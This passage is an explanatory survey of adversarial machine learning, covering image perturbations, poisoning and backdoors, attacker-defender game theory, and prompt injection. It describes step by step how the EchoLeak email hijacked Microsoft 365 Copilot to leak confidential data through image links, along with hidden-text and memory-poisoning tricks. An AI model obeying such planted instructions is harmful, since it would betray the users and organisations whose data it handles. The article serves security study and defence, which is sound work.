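# Attackers and defenders in adversarial machine learning: why attacks stay hidden and whether the attacker's advantage is inherent

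## What an attack on a learned model is, and what it means to have the advantage

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data and defences against them. These systems include spam filters, image classifiers, malware scanners and the language models behind chatbots and software agents. An attacker designs an input, a document or a piece of training data so that the model produces a wrong or harmful output. The operator, the person or organisation that runs the model and is responsible for what it does, often doesn't notice. Researchers have mostly found attacking easier than defending, and they disagree about whether it has to be.

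Early practical work concerned spam. In 2004 two groups showed that altered messages could get past the simple filters of the day, according to the taxonomy of attacks by NIST (2025), the US standards agency. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, Battista Biggio and colleagues found a general way to calculate and apply the small change to an input that pushes a model furthest towards a wrong answer. Szegedy's group used it to fool neural networks that classify images. Much current work concerns language-model agents, which read email and web pages and act on a user's behalf.

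### How a learned model produces an answer

The rule that separates pictures of cats from pictures of dogs is hard to write down. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, by Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, describes the alternative of defining a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and letting an algorithm set them from examples of inputs paired with the right outputs. The model is written f(x; θ), where x is the input as a list of numbers (the brightness of each pixel, say) and θ stands for the parameters. A classifier usually outputs a probability for each class, and the system reports the most probable one. Training adjusts θ to bring the model's outputs closer to the right answers, and θ normally stays fixed afterward.

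A language model is the same sort of function. Its input is text, cut into words and pieces of words, and its output is a probability for every piece that could come next. Software picks one piece, adds it to the text and runs the model again, and repeats this until the reply is complete. In an agent, some of the reply consists of commands, which the surrounding software carries out.

Neither case has a written rule that an operator could read and check. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that developers do not understand how language models do most of what they do. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) gives a glimpse of what a checkable rule might look like. Researchers trained small language models with most of the weights forced to zero, then isolated the few connections that determine whether the model closes a Python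 string with a single or a double quotation mark. Large parts of these models remain unexplained, and they are far smaller than the ones in commercial use.

So operators instead test the model on examples it was not trained on and count the errors. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) explain in *SoK*, a survey of security in machine learning, that test accuracy is an average over inputs that resemble the training data. A model could score 100% and still be wrong on a great many inputs that almost never occur naturally but that an attacker can create.

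### Kinds of attack and kinds of access

The best-known attack alters an input. *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) gives the standard example, in which an attacker adds a faint, carefully calculated pattern to a photograph of a panda. The model then labels the photograph a gibbon with high confidence, although a person still sees a panda.

Poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied SpamBayes, a filter that learned to recognise spam from past messages. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless, and a more targeted version kept particular legitimate emails from reaching a chosen victim. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears when an input contains the attacker's trigger.

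In a prompt injection, the attacker places text in material that a language model reads, and the model acts on it as an instruction. CyberScoop described a demonstration by OpenAI in which an automated attacker put an email in a user's inbox with instructions for the user's agent to send a resignation letter to the boss. When the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the planted email and sent the resignation instead. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the agent is a valuable target because it clicks and types inside the user's own browser. NIST traces many such weaknesses to the fact that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. Databases have had a similar flaw for decades, in which text that a visitor types into a form runs as a command.

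How much an attacker can do depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker sees the model's weights and can calculate the most damaging change directly. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Some attackers have access between the two, such as those who know a model's design but not its weights. A threat model is a description of what the attacker knows, can change and wants, and any claim that a defence works applies to a particular threat model.

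Keeping a model's weights secret protects it less than one might expect, because an attacker can train or download a similar model, called a surrogate, develop an attack on it with full white-box access, and then try that attack on the target. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) consider this the most realistic way to attack image classifiers, since operators guard their weights and can limit how many queries an outsider sends.

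### The definitions in symbols

The field has no standard definition of an adversarial example, as Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term, has acknowledged. Goodfellow's preferred version covers any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake. Mathematical work mostly uses a narrower one, in which the input must also stay close to an ordinary input that a person would judge correctly. Let x be that ordinary input, y its correct label and f(x) the model's answer. An adversarial example is an input x′ that satisfies two conditions:

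‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε  and  f(x′) ≠ y

The bars denote some measure of distance, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. In their experiments, Fenaux and colleagues measure distance as the largest change to any single colour value, and they set ε to 8/255 for the tiny pictures in the CIFAR-10 dataset. The attacker may therefore change every colour value in a picture by up to eight steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

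The budget is a proxy for human judgement, because a person will see the same thing in both pictures if ε is small enough. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, call this a simplification of human perception that is adequate when ε is sufficiently small. Such a budget does not work well for prompt injection, where the planted text can be any length and in plain view. Researchers there usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result.

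Robust risk measures how exposed a model is as a whole:

R(f, ε) = P[ some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε has f(x′) ≠ y ]

Here P is the probability over ordinary inputs x and their labels y. Robust risk is the share of inputs on which some change within the budget makes the model wrong. It equals the ordinary error rate at ε = 0 and never falls as ε grows.

An attack can greatly increase a classifier's risk. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) gives an example with three possible inputs, −1, 0 and 1. Half the time, the correct label is "minus" and the input is 0. The other half, the correct label is "plus" and the input is −1 or 1 with equal chance. Classifier A answers "plus" at −1 and "minus" everywhere else. It errs only on the input 1, so its ordinary risk is 1/4. If an attacker can move any input by up to 1, moving 0 to −1 produces a wrong "plus" and moving −1 to 0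 produces a wrong "minus". The input 1 was already misclassified, so A now errs on every input and its robust risk is 1.

### One input against all inputs

A defender has to establish that no x′ works, because an attacker needs only one. In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) describe this difference in terms of bounds. Finding n failing inputs in testing establishes that at least n inputs fail, whereas security requires some assurance that at most n do. A model that withstands a quick attack in testing may still fail against a slower one that nobody tried.

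The point holds for agents too. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers from three universities ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small language model. PISmith produced 7,132 working injections and RL-Hammer 4,282. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection, then tried three unfamiliar attacks on both copies. At worst, the attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection and on 11 against the other. The test was small, and the researchers chose the tasks because they were weak spots, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups. The researchers attribute it partly to the tools repeatedly rewording a few tricks. Thousands of blocked attacks may therefore cover very little of what an attacker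 could try.

The difference can also be written with quantifiers. An attack on a given model succeeds if there exists an x′ within the budget that changes the answer. Robust training succeeds if there exist parameters θ such that for all x′ within the budget the answer stays the same. Marro and Lombardi proved that, for a common type of neural network, the attacker's question is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest search problems whose solutions are quick to check. Because of the extra "for all", the defender's question, even for a single input, is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a class one level higher. Computer scientists generally believe that such problems would stay hard even for a machine that could solve every NP problem in one step.

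These are worst-case results about networks that Marro and Lombardi built for the proof, so they don't measure how hard attack and defense are in practice. The same theorem shows that attacking is also hard in the worst case, yet attackers still succeed. On small image classifiers, Marro and Lombardi's pools of standard attacks, which aren't guaranteed to succeed, found adversarial examples that were on average only 2% to 5% further from the original than the nearest possible one.

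### A game in which one side commits first

The defender trains a model and puts it into use. The attacker then studies it and responds. Game theorists call this a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game. In the version that *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (2022) sets out, the leader chooses θ, the follower chooses a change no larger than ε for each input, and whatever one side gains the other loses. The defender's problem is then

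min over θ of the average, over inputs, of [ max over x′ within ε of the loss at x′ ]

where the loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. The paper proves that the game has an equilibrium, and that the defender's part of it is the exact solution to adversarial training, the practice of training a model on altered inputs together with their correct labels. Real training runs only approximate that solution. Nor does the theorem promise that the best available θ is a good one.

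The toy case shows how much the attacker gains by moving last. Let classifier B be the mirror image of A, answering "plus" only at 1, so that it also has a robust risk of 1. Suppose the defender tosses a coin for each input to choose between A and B, and the attacker has to act before the coin lands. The "plus" inputs are still misclassified, because the attacker moves them to 0, where both classifiers answer "minus". But whichever way the attacker moves an input of 0, only one of the two classifiers is fooled. The robust risk falls from 1 to 3/4. If instead the attacker had to commit first, and always moved 0 to 1, the defender could use A alone and reduce the risk to 1/2. If both sides toss coins, the risk is 3/4, and neither can do better by changing only its own plan.

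In this example, randomising removes the benefit of moving last, but most of the risk remains. A defender who answered "minus" to everything instead of using either classifier would have a robust risk of only 1/2, but the ordinary risk would double from 1/4 to 1/2. Operators can rarely accept that, because a defence that ruins the model's everyday accuracy is useless to them.

An attacker who works through a surrogate never sees the target, so Fenaux and colleagues treat that case as a game of simultaneous moves rather than one with a leader and a follower. Using nine attacks and 181 image classifiers, they also measured how much a little information helps the attacker. Attackers did better when the surrogate and the target were both hardened or both plain. On CIFAR-10, a plain surrogate reduced the accuracy of plain targets by about 49 percentage points more than the best hardened surrogate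 did. Against hardened targets, the advantage from matching was only about 5 points. Merely announcing that a model is hardened may therefore help attackers.

The defender can also move after the attacker. Marro and Lombardi describe a defence, Counter-Attack, that runs its own attack on every input. If a change within ε produces a different answer, the system withholds its own answer and can pass the input to a slower model or a person. An adversarial example within the budget always triggers this check, because the original input lies within ε of it and gets a different answer. Reversing the order of moves also swaps the complexity results. Running the check is NP-hard, while evading it with a larger budget is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. The check also stops legitimate inputs near a boundary between two answers, and a model with adversarial examples near every input would never answer.

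### Four senses of "advantage"

In 2017 Goodfellow and Papernot left open whether defending is hopeless in theory or whether some best strategy would give the defender the advantage. The question is hard to settle partly because "the attacker has the advantage" can mean at least four things.

Saying that the attacker has the advantage may mean that every model accurate enough to be useful has failures, so its robust risk is above zero. This is a claim about models, and its truth doesn't depend on whether there are any attackers.

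The attacker's advantage may mean that failures are easy to find, but failures can exist without being easy to find. Every cipher has a key that decrypts it, and anyone could in principle try all the keys, but for a good cipher the search would take far too long. For this reason, Goodfellow and Papernot judge that the defender seems to be ahead in cryptography. NIST notes that widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs on which much of modern cryptography relies.

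A different claim is that the attacker knows more than the defender. Marro and Lombardi observe that an attacker can probe a model with ordinary queries, while the defender cannot examine an attack that does not exist yet. The defender has to guess what adversarial examples will look like, and an attacker who learns of the guess can build one that looks different. The size of this advantage depends a good deal on what the operator reveals.

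Finally, the attacker may move last. Even a black-box attacker, who knows little about the model, can have this advantage because they act after the model's release.

Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for another. A proof that every model has failures does not show how hard it is to find one, and a defence that an attacker studied and then broke may have failed because the attacker moved second. The main explanations of the attacker's advantage rest on different claims. Researchers who think the advantage is built into learning argue about whether failures must exist, and sometimes about what avoiding them would require. Others emphasise that the attacker moves second. Those who blame today's data and training methods accept that present models have failures but expect better models to have fewer. Those who focus on the system around the model care most about what an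 attacker can see, reach and retry.

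## Inputs that look normal to people and mislead the model

In the panda photograph that a classifier labelled a gibbon, the attack changed each colour value by only about one step on the scale from 0 to 255. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, note that ordinary image files discard any difference finer than one step, so a classifier should not react to changes that small. They then use a short calculation to show how it can react anyway.

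### How small changes add up

A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels can be stored as 10,000 brightness values, from 0 for black to 1 for white. A linear classifier multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the classifier answers "cat" when the score is above zero and "dog" otherwise.

An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which is negligible on its own. But all the changes push the same way, so the total shift is

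10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0

A picture's score falls from 0.6 to −0.4, so the model now labels it a dog instead of a cat. Each pixel has changed by about two and a half steps out of 255, which is very hard to see.

Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel gets brighter or darker by 0.01, about half the changes raise the score and the other half lower it, so they nearly cancel, typically leaving a change of √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. The attack changes the score a hundred times as much as the noise does, although both change every pixel by the same amount.

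In general, if each of n pixels can change by at most ε and the average weight has size m, the attack shifts the score by εmn and random noise shifts it by about εm√n. The attack's shift is about √n times as large as the noise's, so the attacker's advantage grows with the number of pixels. With the same weights and only 100 pixels, the attack would shift the score by 0.01.

This is also why testing or training a model with random noise says little about attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with random noise added, and the networks still got 86% to 90% of deliberately altered digits wrong. A network trained on deliberately altered digits got 17.9% wrong. (The budget in these tests was a quarter of the brightness range, which is visible, though people can still read the digits easily.)

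Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though nonlinear, behave almost linearly because their designers make them that way so they are easier to train. To attack a network, they treated it as linear around each image of a digit, worked out which way to change each pixel to increase the network's error, and changed all the pixels in a single step. One type of network then misread 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

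This explanation is doubtful for deep networks. Many of them are made of linear pieces joined at bends, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a picture and its attacked version usually lie on different pieces, with more bends in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The linear calculation shows that invisible changes can decide an answer, and a single step of this kind does fool deep networks, but something more than linearity seems to be involved.

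### Patterns that predict well but mean nothing to people

The calculation takes the weights as given, so it doesn't explain why training would produce a model that depends on details people can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that those details are useful. Training adjusts a model to predict labels and does nothing to favour the evidence a person would use. A faint pattern that tends to occur in photographs of cats can therefore reduce the model's errors, just as ears and whiskers do.

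They define this for a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. It is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robust if that stays true when an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to each picture:

useful: average of y · f(x) > 0

robust: average of [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

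A non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second. It helps on ordinary pictures, and an attacker can reverse what it indicates.

To test whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier, picked a target class for each training picture, and altered the picture slightly until the classifier gave that class. They then labelled each altered picture with its target class. To a person, the resulting set looked wrongly labelled, with a dog labelled "cat" or a ship labelled "frog". They trained a new model on this set alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures.

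When the target classes were chosen at random, the new model scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.3% for a model trained normally. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. On Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, the new model scored 87.9% and the normally trained model scored 96.6%.

In a second, harder version, the target depended on the true class, so every dog, for instance, carried the same wrong label. A model that learned from visible shapes would have learned that wrong label for dogs and failed on nearly all the test pictures. The new models still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet. That accuracy could only have come from the alterations, so they must have carried real information about the classes.

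The result also helps explain why an attack developed on a surrogate so often works on another model, since models trained on similar data are likely to pick up similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled pictures, and attacks developed on the original classifier most often fooled the designs that learned most from those pictures.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0%, and 33.4% on the harder version. The finding holds up, though the second figure is about ten points lower than in the original experiment.

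Researchers disagree more about how useful the patterns are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made pictures that contained only the non-robust patterns and used them to train models in four ways. One was ordinary training on labels, and the other three learn from unlabelled pictures, for example by filling in masked parts. In the worst of the four cases on CIFAR-10, the patterns gave 31% of the accuracy that ordinary pictures gave, while robust features gave 79%. Li and colleagues conclude that the patterns are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. This is little help to an operator whose classifier learned from labels, because the shortcut works for that kind of training, but it suggests that the weakness depends on the training method as well as the data.

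Some attacks don't use these patterns. Crawford and colleagues trained four extra copies of a classifier from different random starting points and tested them on pictures that had fooled the original. If the copies changed their answers too, the attack had probably used a pattern in the data. If they didn't, the attack had exploited a flaw specific to the original's weights, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug. In 64% of successful attacks at a budget of 1/255, the copies' outputs moved less than a tenth as far as they do between ordinary pictures of the two classes. At 8/255, this was true of only 0.2%.

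Bugs are also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues applied the small crops, rotations and colour shifts used in training to a set of bugs, the classifier returned to the correct answer on about 86% of them, whereas ordinary attacks kept the attacker's answer 95% of the time. An attacker who can't see the target's weights would therefore do better to exploit patterns in the data, which other models are likely to have learned too.

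### What happens inside the network

Gorton and Lewis (2025) offer a rival explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, based on the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. The features then have to share neurons, so activating one also activates others slightly. On ordinary inputs this interference is small, and the network learns to filter it out. An attacker can choose many unrelated features that interfere with the same target and activate each one slightly, and the effects add up much as those of the pixels do in the linear example.

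Gorton and Lewis's evidence comes mostly from toy models that represent 100 features with only 20 neurons. When they increased superposition, the models became easier to attack, and when they trained the models to resist attacks, superposition fell. In a real image classifier, they could test only the second effect, and only with an indirect measure. They say there is still no consensus on the mechanism. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes more modestly that interference is enough to make a model vulnerable but isn't necessary, and that this explanation complements the others.

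The two accounts may fit together. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave toy models 30 strong features and 70 that were thirty times weaker, to represent non-robust patterns. Training against attacks made the models drop exactly the weak features, which left fewer features to pack into the models. Real data, however, has no such clean division. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust patterns are entangled with ones people recognise, and so may be less meaningless than they look.

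Which account is right matters little to an attacker who wants to stay hidden, because under all of them, what changes a model's answer is partly different from what changes a person's.

### Small changes and commercial models

Large commercial models that describe pictures in words have the same weakness. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, altered pictures so that a model would describe a different picture they had chosen. A model described one altered photograph of ducks as a rusty metal object partly under water. The attack could change each colour value by up to 16/255, twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10. They tested it on 100 pairs of pictures, and by their measure it succeeded 97% of the time on GPT-5, 85% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 70% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

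The measure is lenient because it counts an attack as a success when the new description scores at least 0.3 out of 1 for similarity to the target. The researchers also gave each target picture three keywords. The descriptions matched all three in only 22%, 17% and 13% of cases, but matched at least one in 78% or more. So the attacks usually moved the description closer to the target picture, but much less often reproduced its full content.

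Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy calculated the changes on eight freely available image models trained with several different methods. Li and colleagues argue that non-robust patterns depend on how a model learns. If so, using a mix of training methods should help an attack work on an unfamiliar model.

Some models are considerably easier to mislead than others. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), targeted attacks on one small model, Granite-Vision, succeeded more than 45% of the time at larger budgets, while attacks on another, Phi-3.5-Vision, succeeded about 2% of the time at every budget. A low success rate may only mean that nobody has tried the right attack yet. The best earlier method that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 20% of the time, and their own method succeeded more than three times as often.

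### Attacks in plain view

An attack can stay hidden even when people can plainly see or hear it, as long as it seems to have an innocent explanation. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) lists several examples. Sharif and colleagues (2016) designed glasses frames that mislead face recognition. Eykholt and colleagues (2018) made stickers that cause a model to misread road signs, and Carlini and Wagner (2018) produced sounds that make transcription software write down the wrong words. Most people who noticed a sticker on a road sign or an odd noise in a recording wouldn't suspect an attack.

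These attacks fall outside the usual mathematical definition, because a sticker changes some pixels completely and leaves the rest unchanged. They are also closer to what most real attackers can do. Someone standing in the street can't adjust the individual pixels a car's camera records, but can put something in front of the camera. Evtimov and colleagues agree with a 2018 review by Gilmer and colleagues, which found no realistic scenario in which the attacker needs the change to be imperceptible.

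Until recently, objects of this kind tended to look like coloured static. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to make a patch that resembles an ordinary picture and stops a robot arm. In simulation, the patch made the arm fail on 86% of runs, although the researchers had no access to the weights of the model controlling it. The arm also failed on 39.5% of runs with a harmless picture in the same place and on 23.5% with no picture, so the attack itself accounts for a little over half of the failures with the patch.

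Han and colleagues then printed a patch and tested it on a real robot arm that was putting a slice of bread in a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into the camera's view, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. An onlooker might well have suspected a mechanical fault. The researchers used six software measures to assess how natural the patches looked, which is weaker evidence than the reactions of people who work beside a robot. Preparing the attack without access to the model's weights also took many queries, with a default budget of about 205,000 per patch.

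### What the operator sees

When an attack on conventional software goes wrong, the program may crash, and a check may reject malformed input, such as a form containing characters that belong in a database command. A fooled classifier gives neither sign, because it returns probabilities for any list of numbers of the right length, and an altered photograph is still a valid photograph.

Evtimov and colleagues had full access to deployed systems with millions of users. They found that the standard practice of rejecting invalid inputs was difficult to apply because, for many systems, nobody could say what a valid input was. A vision system in a car should presumably ignore a picture of a stop sign on a billboard, but the large datasets used for training don't label printed signs separately from real ones.

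After an attack, the log may record the time, the account, the file and the model's answer, all of which look normal. The confidence score doesn't help either if the model is confidently wrong. A later reviewer will find a wrong answer, but the model gives wrong answers every day without being attacked. Evtimov and colleagues point out that it is hard to know whether a model is under attack or has received a genuine input of a new kind.

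Attacks are even harder to see in accuracy figures. Suppose a model handles a million requests and gets 95% of them right, which leaves 50,000 errors. If an attacker turns 20 of the right answers into wrong ones, accuracy falls to 94.998%, which still appears as 95.0% when rounded to one decimal place. Even without attacks, the number of errors would typically vary by about 220 in either direction by chance, so the attacker would need more than 400 successes before the total began to look unusual.

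That calculation assumes the operator knows the right answer to every request. In practice, an operator might have people check a random sample of, say, 10,000 requests. The sample would contain about 500 ordinary errors, and the chance that it included even one of the 20 attacks would be about 18%. If it did include one, the reviewers would still have to distinguish it from the ordinary errors.

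The average also gives all errors equal weight, but attackers don't choose their targets at random. If the model screens files for malware, 20 extra mistakes could leave 20 computers infected.

Failed attempts are more likely to expose an attacker. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first try, even when they knew every detail of the system. They recommend cutting off users who send several suspicious inputs. In video, an attack object often fools the model in some frames but not others, so an answer that changes between frames may indicate an attack. A detector, a test that flags suspicious inputs, can check for signs like these.

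But an attacker can make the failed attempts on other models. The strongest version of Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's attack sent the target model 121 queries for each picture, which an operator might notice. Another version used only surrogate models until the attack was ready, and still succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each of those attacks would appear in the target's log as a single request to describe a picture.

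A weakness can stay open for a long time after it is discovered. Evtimov and colleagues saw systems in which other software relied on a model's stored outputs, so engineers had to keep the old, vulnerable model running until its replacement had produced enough data of its own.

### Working back from an attack to the attacker

An operator who does find an attack will want to know who was behind it, or at least what kind of attacker to prepare for. In *SHERLOC*, Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026) prove a limit on how much the attack itself can reveal. They describe an attacker by the three parts of a threat model: the attacker's beliefs about the model (K), the changes they can make (C) and their aims (O). The theorem concerns this profile, not the attacker's name or address.

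For a linear model, they prove that different profiles can lead to exactly the same attack. For any observed attack, and any values of two of the profile's three parts (K, C and O), some choice of the third makes that attack the best one available. So even an operator who knew two parts for certain couldn't, in general, deduce the third from the attack.

Suppose an operator finds a picture altered only in its left half. The operator can't tell from the picture alone why the attacker left the right half unchanged. The attacker might have been able to alter only the left half, or might have been able to alter the whole picture but believed that the model ignored the right half. Or the model might have several outputs, and the attacker cared only about one that depends on the left half. The sensible response might differ depending on the reason.

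Choi and colleagues also built software that searches for a profile consistent with the attacks an operator has seen. On linear models, it reproduced the attacks almost perfectly but got the profile wrong. They scored its estimate of the attacker's abilities on a scale where 1 is as good as knowing the truth and 0 is no better than the starting guess. The score was 1.00 with two input values and 0.07 with sixteen, even though the software had extra information.

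Attacks on more complicated models reveal more about the attacker, because the best attack varies from input to input and each new example narrows the possibilities. On polynomial models, the software recovered the attacker's abilities and aims almost completely in artificial data. Its score for the attacker's beliefs stayed near 0.5, whether it had 100 attacks to study or 5,000. The theorem covers only linear models, so it does not prove that attacks on deep networks are equally uninformative.

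A wrong profile of the attacker can still be useful. When Choi and colleagues hardened models against the profile the software inferred, they got roughly 90% to 100% of the improvement that the true profile would have given, in most cases where there was a measurable improvement. An operator may therefore be able to prepare for more attacks of the same kind without learning what the attacker knew or wanted. However, the method needs examples of altered inputs, each paired with its original. An operator who received only the altered version would first have to notice the attack and then reconstruct the original.

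## Instructions that a machine reads and people do not see

Attacks on image classifiers rely on calculation, but an attacker can write a prompt injection in ordinary language. The injection can work because a language model cannot reliably identify the source of the instructions it receives. It can stay hidden because people often see a different version of the document from the one the model receives.

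### One sequence of text

Suppose an employee asks an AI office assistant to summarise an email. The software around the model builds a prompt from the operator's standing instructions, the employee's request and the text of the email, in that order. It then splits the prompt into tokens, which are words and pieces of words, and passes them to the model as a single sequence.

Developers can put markers around the email and train the model to give the text inside them less authority. But the markers are tokens too, and the model's tendency to respect them is learned, so it can fail. Databases are easier to protect from planted commands because a programmer can restrict the form an input takes, as Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak*. An assistant that summarises emails has to accept any sentence, and its summary has to depend on what the email says.

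Federico Torrielli and colleagues at the University of Turin tested how often ChatGPT and Gemini follow hidden instructions by planting them in 100 real academic papers and collecting 42,000 outputs. Search Engine Journal reports that three kinds of instruction each worked more than 98% of the time on both systems: to review the paper favourably, to refuse the task, and to send the reviewer to an outside web address.

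Models sometimes recognise planted instructions and ignore them, but hidden text may still affect their output. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes giving two assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz with five printed problems and an optional challenge. The file also contained invisible text, including a sixth problem and several requests addressed to AI systems. Neither assistant visibly complied with those requests. Both solved the sixth problem, while noting that it wasn't on the printed page, and Codex added that it was treating notes addressed to AI as content rather than instructions.

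An extra algebra problem doesn't look like an order, so an assistant that refuses orders from documents may still solve it. The hidden text did no harm here, but it changed what the assistants treated as their task. Howard ran each assistant only once on each version of the quiz, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

### Two versions of the same page

A PDF file contains instructions for drawing a page and, usually, text that software can extract. The extractable text lets people search a document, copy from it or have it read aloud, but it does not have to match what appears on the page. Similarly, a web page's source code can contain text that the browser does not display.

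Attackers can hide instructions from people in simple ways. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists text that is the same colour as the background, about one point high, beyond the edge of the page, behind something else, or in a layer that document viewers don't display. On web pages, attackers also make text nearly transparent or tag it as hidden, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Others put it in source code comments or in metadata that describes the page to other software.

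Some 25 years ago, website owners used white text on a white background to feed keywords to search engines, as Search Engine Journal points out. The hidden keywords could improve a page's ranking. A sentence hidden the same way can now affect what an AI assistant concludes or does.

Companies have also hidden instructions behind buttons that offer an AI summary of a web page. Clicking one opened an assistant with a request already filled in, which included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stored that in its memory, it could affect recommendations in later conversations. In February 2026, Microsoft reported finding 50 distinct prompt injections of this kind, from 31 companies, in links sent by email over 60 days.

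### EchoLeak, from the email to the leak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), the best-documented attack on a commercial assistant, did not need invisible text. Researchers at Aim Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, developed it against Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account.

Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. It searches for relevant material and adds what it finds to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Outsiders can't use a company's Copilot, but they can add text to the material it searches by emailing employees.

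The attack began with an email that read like office guidance for its recipient. It never mentioned AI, and it got past Microsoft's prompt-injection filter. An employee who opened it would have seen a long message about topics such as leave and the induction of new staff. The email only had to be in the mailbox, and nobody needed to open it.

Later, the employee asked Copilot a routine work question. Because the email covered many everyday subjects, Copilot's search was likely to return part of it. Copilot then put that part into the prompt beside confidential company material. While this happened, the employee could see only their own question.

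The planted text directed the model to pick out the most sensitive information in the prompt and write it into the web address of an image. Copilot was supposed to remove outside links from its answers, but it missed links written in a less common format. When the answer appeared, the employee's browser tried to load the image, which sent out the address with the sensitive information in it. The browser would load images only from approved sites, so the researchers routed the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list.

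Reddy and Gujral write that the victim would have noticed at most what looked like a broken link or image. Copilot didn't name the email as a source because the attackers had included a line asking the reader never to refer to it, citing compliance. Each event would have looked ordinary in a log: an email arrived, an employee asked a question, and a browser requested an image through a Microsoft service.

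Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies made it public on 11 June. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft said no customers were affected, according to Aim Security's *EchoLeak* page. Victims of such an attack would have had little to report, so Microsoft's statement rests mostly on what it could see in its own records.

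The discoverers' accounts differ on whether a customer could have prevented the attack. Ravia wrote that, as far as Aim knew, no administrator setting would have stopped it, while Aim wrote on its page that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore outside email. That option may have come with the fix, since Reddy and Gujral cite reports that Microsoft's patches added restrictions of this kind.

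An attack using a related flaw, ShadowLeak, did rely on invisible text. The attacker emailed the victim hidden instructions for ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which users could connect to Gmail. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers and sent the stolen data from there, so the victim's computer and company network might have had no record of the request. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

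### Injections on the open web

EchoLeak and ShadowLeak were demonstrations by researchers. To find out what instructions other people were planting, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages, and published its findings in April 2026. Its researchers first looked for phrases typical of prompt injections, but this mostly turned up articles about prompt injection. They then used Gemini to judge whether each passage was out of place and checked the remaining cases by hand.

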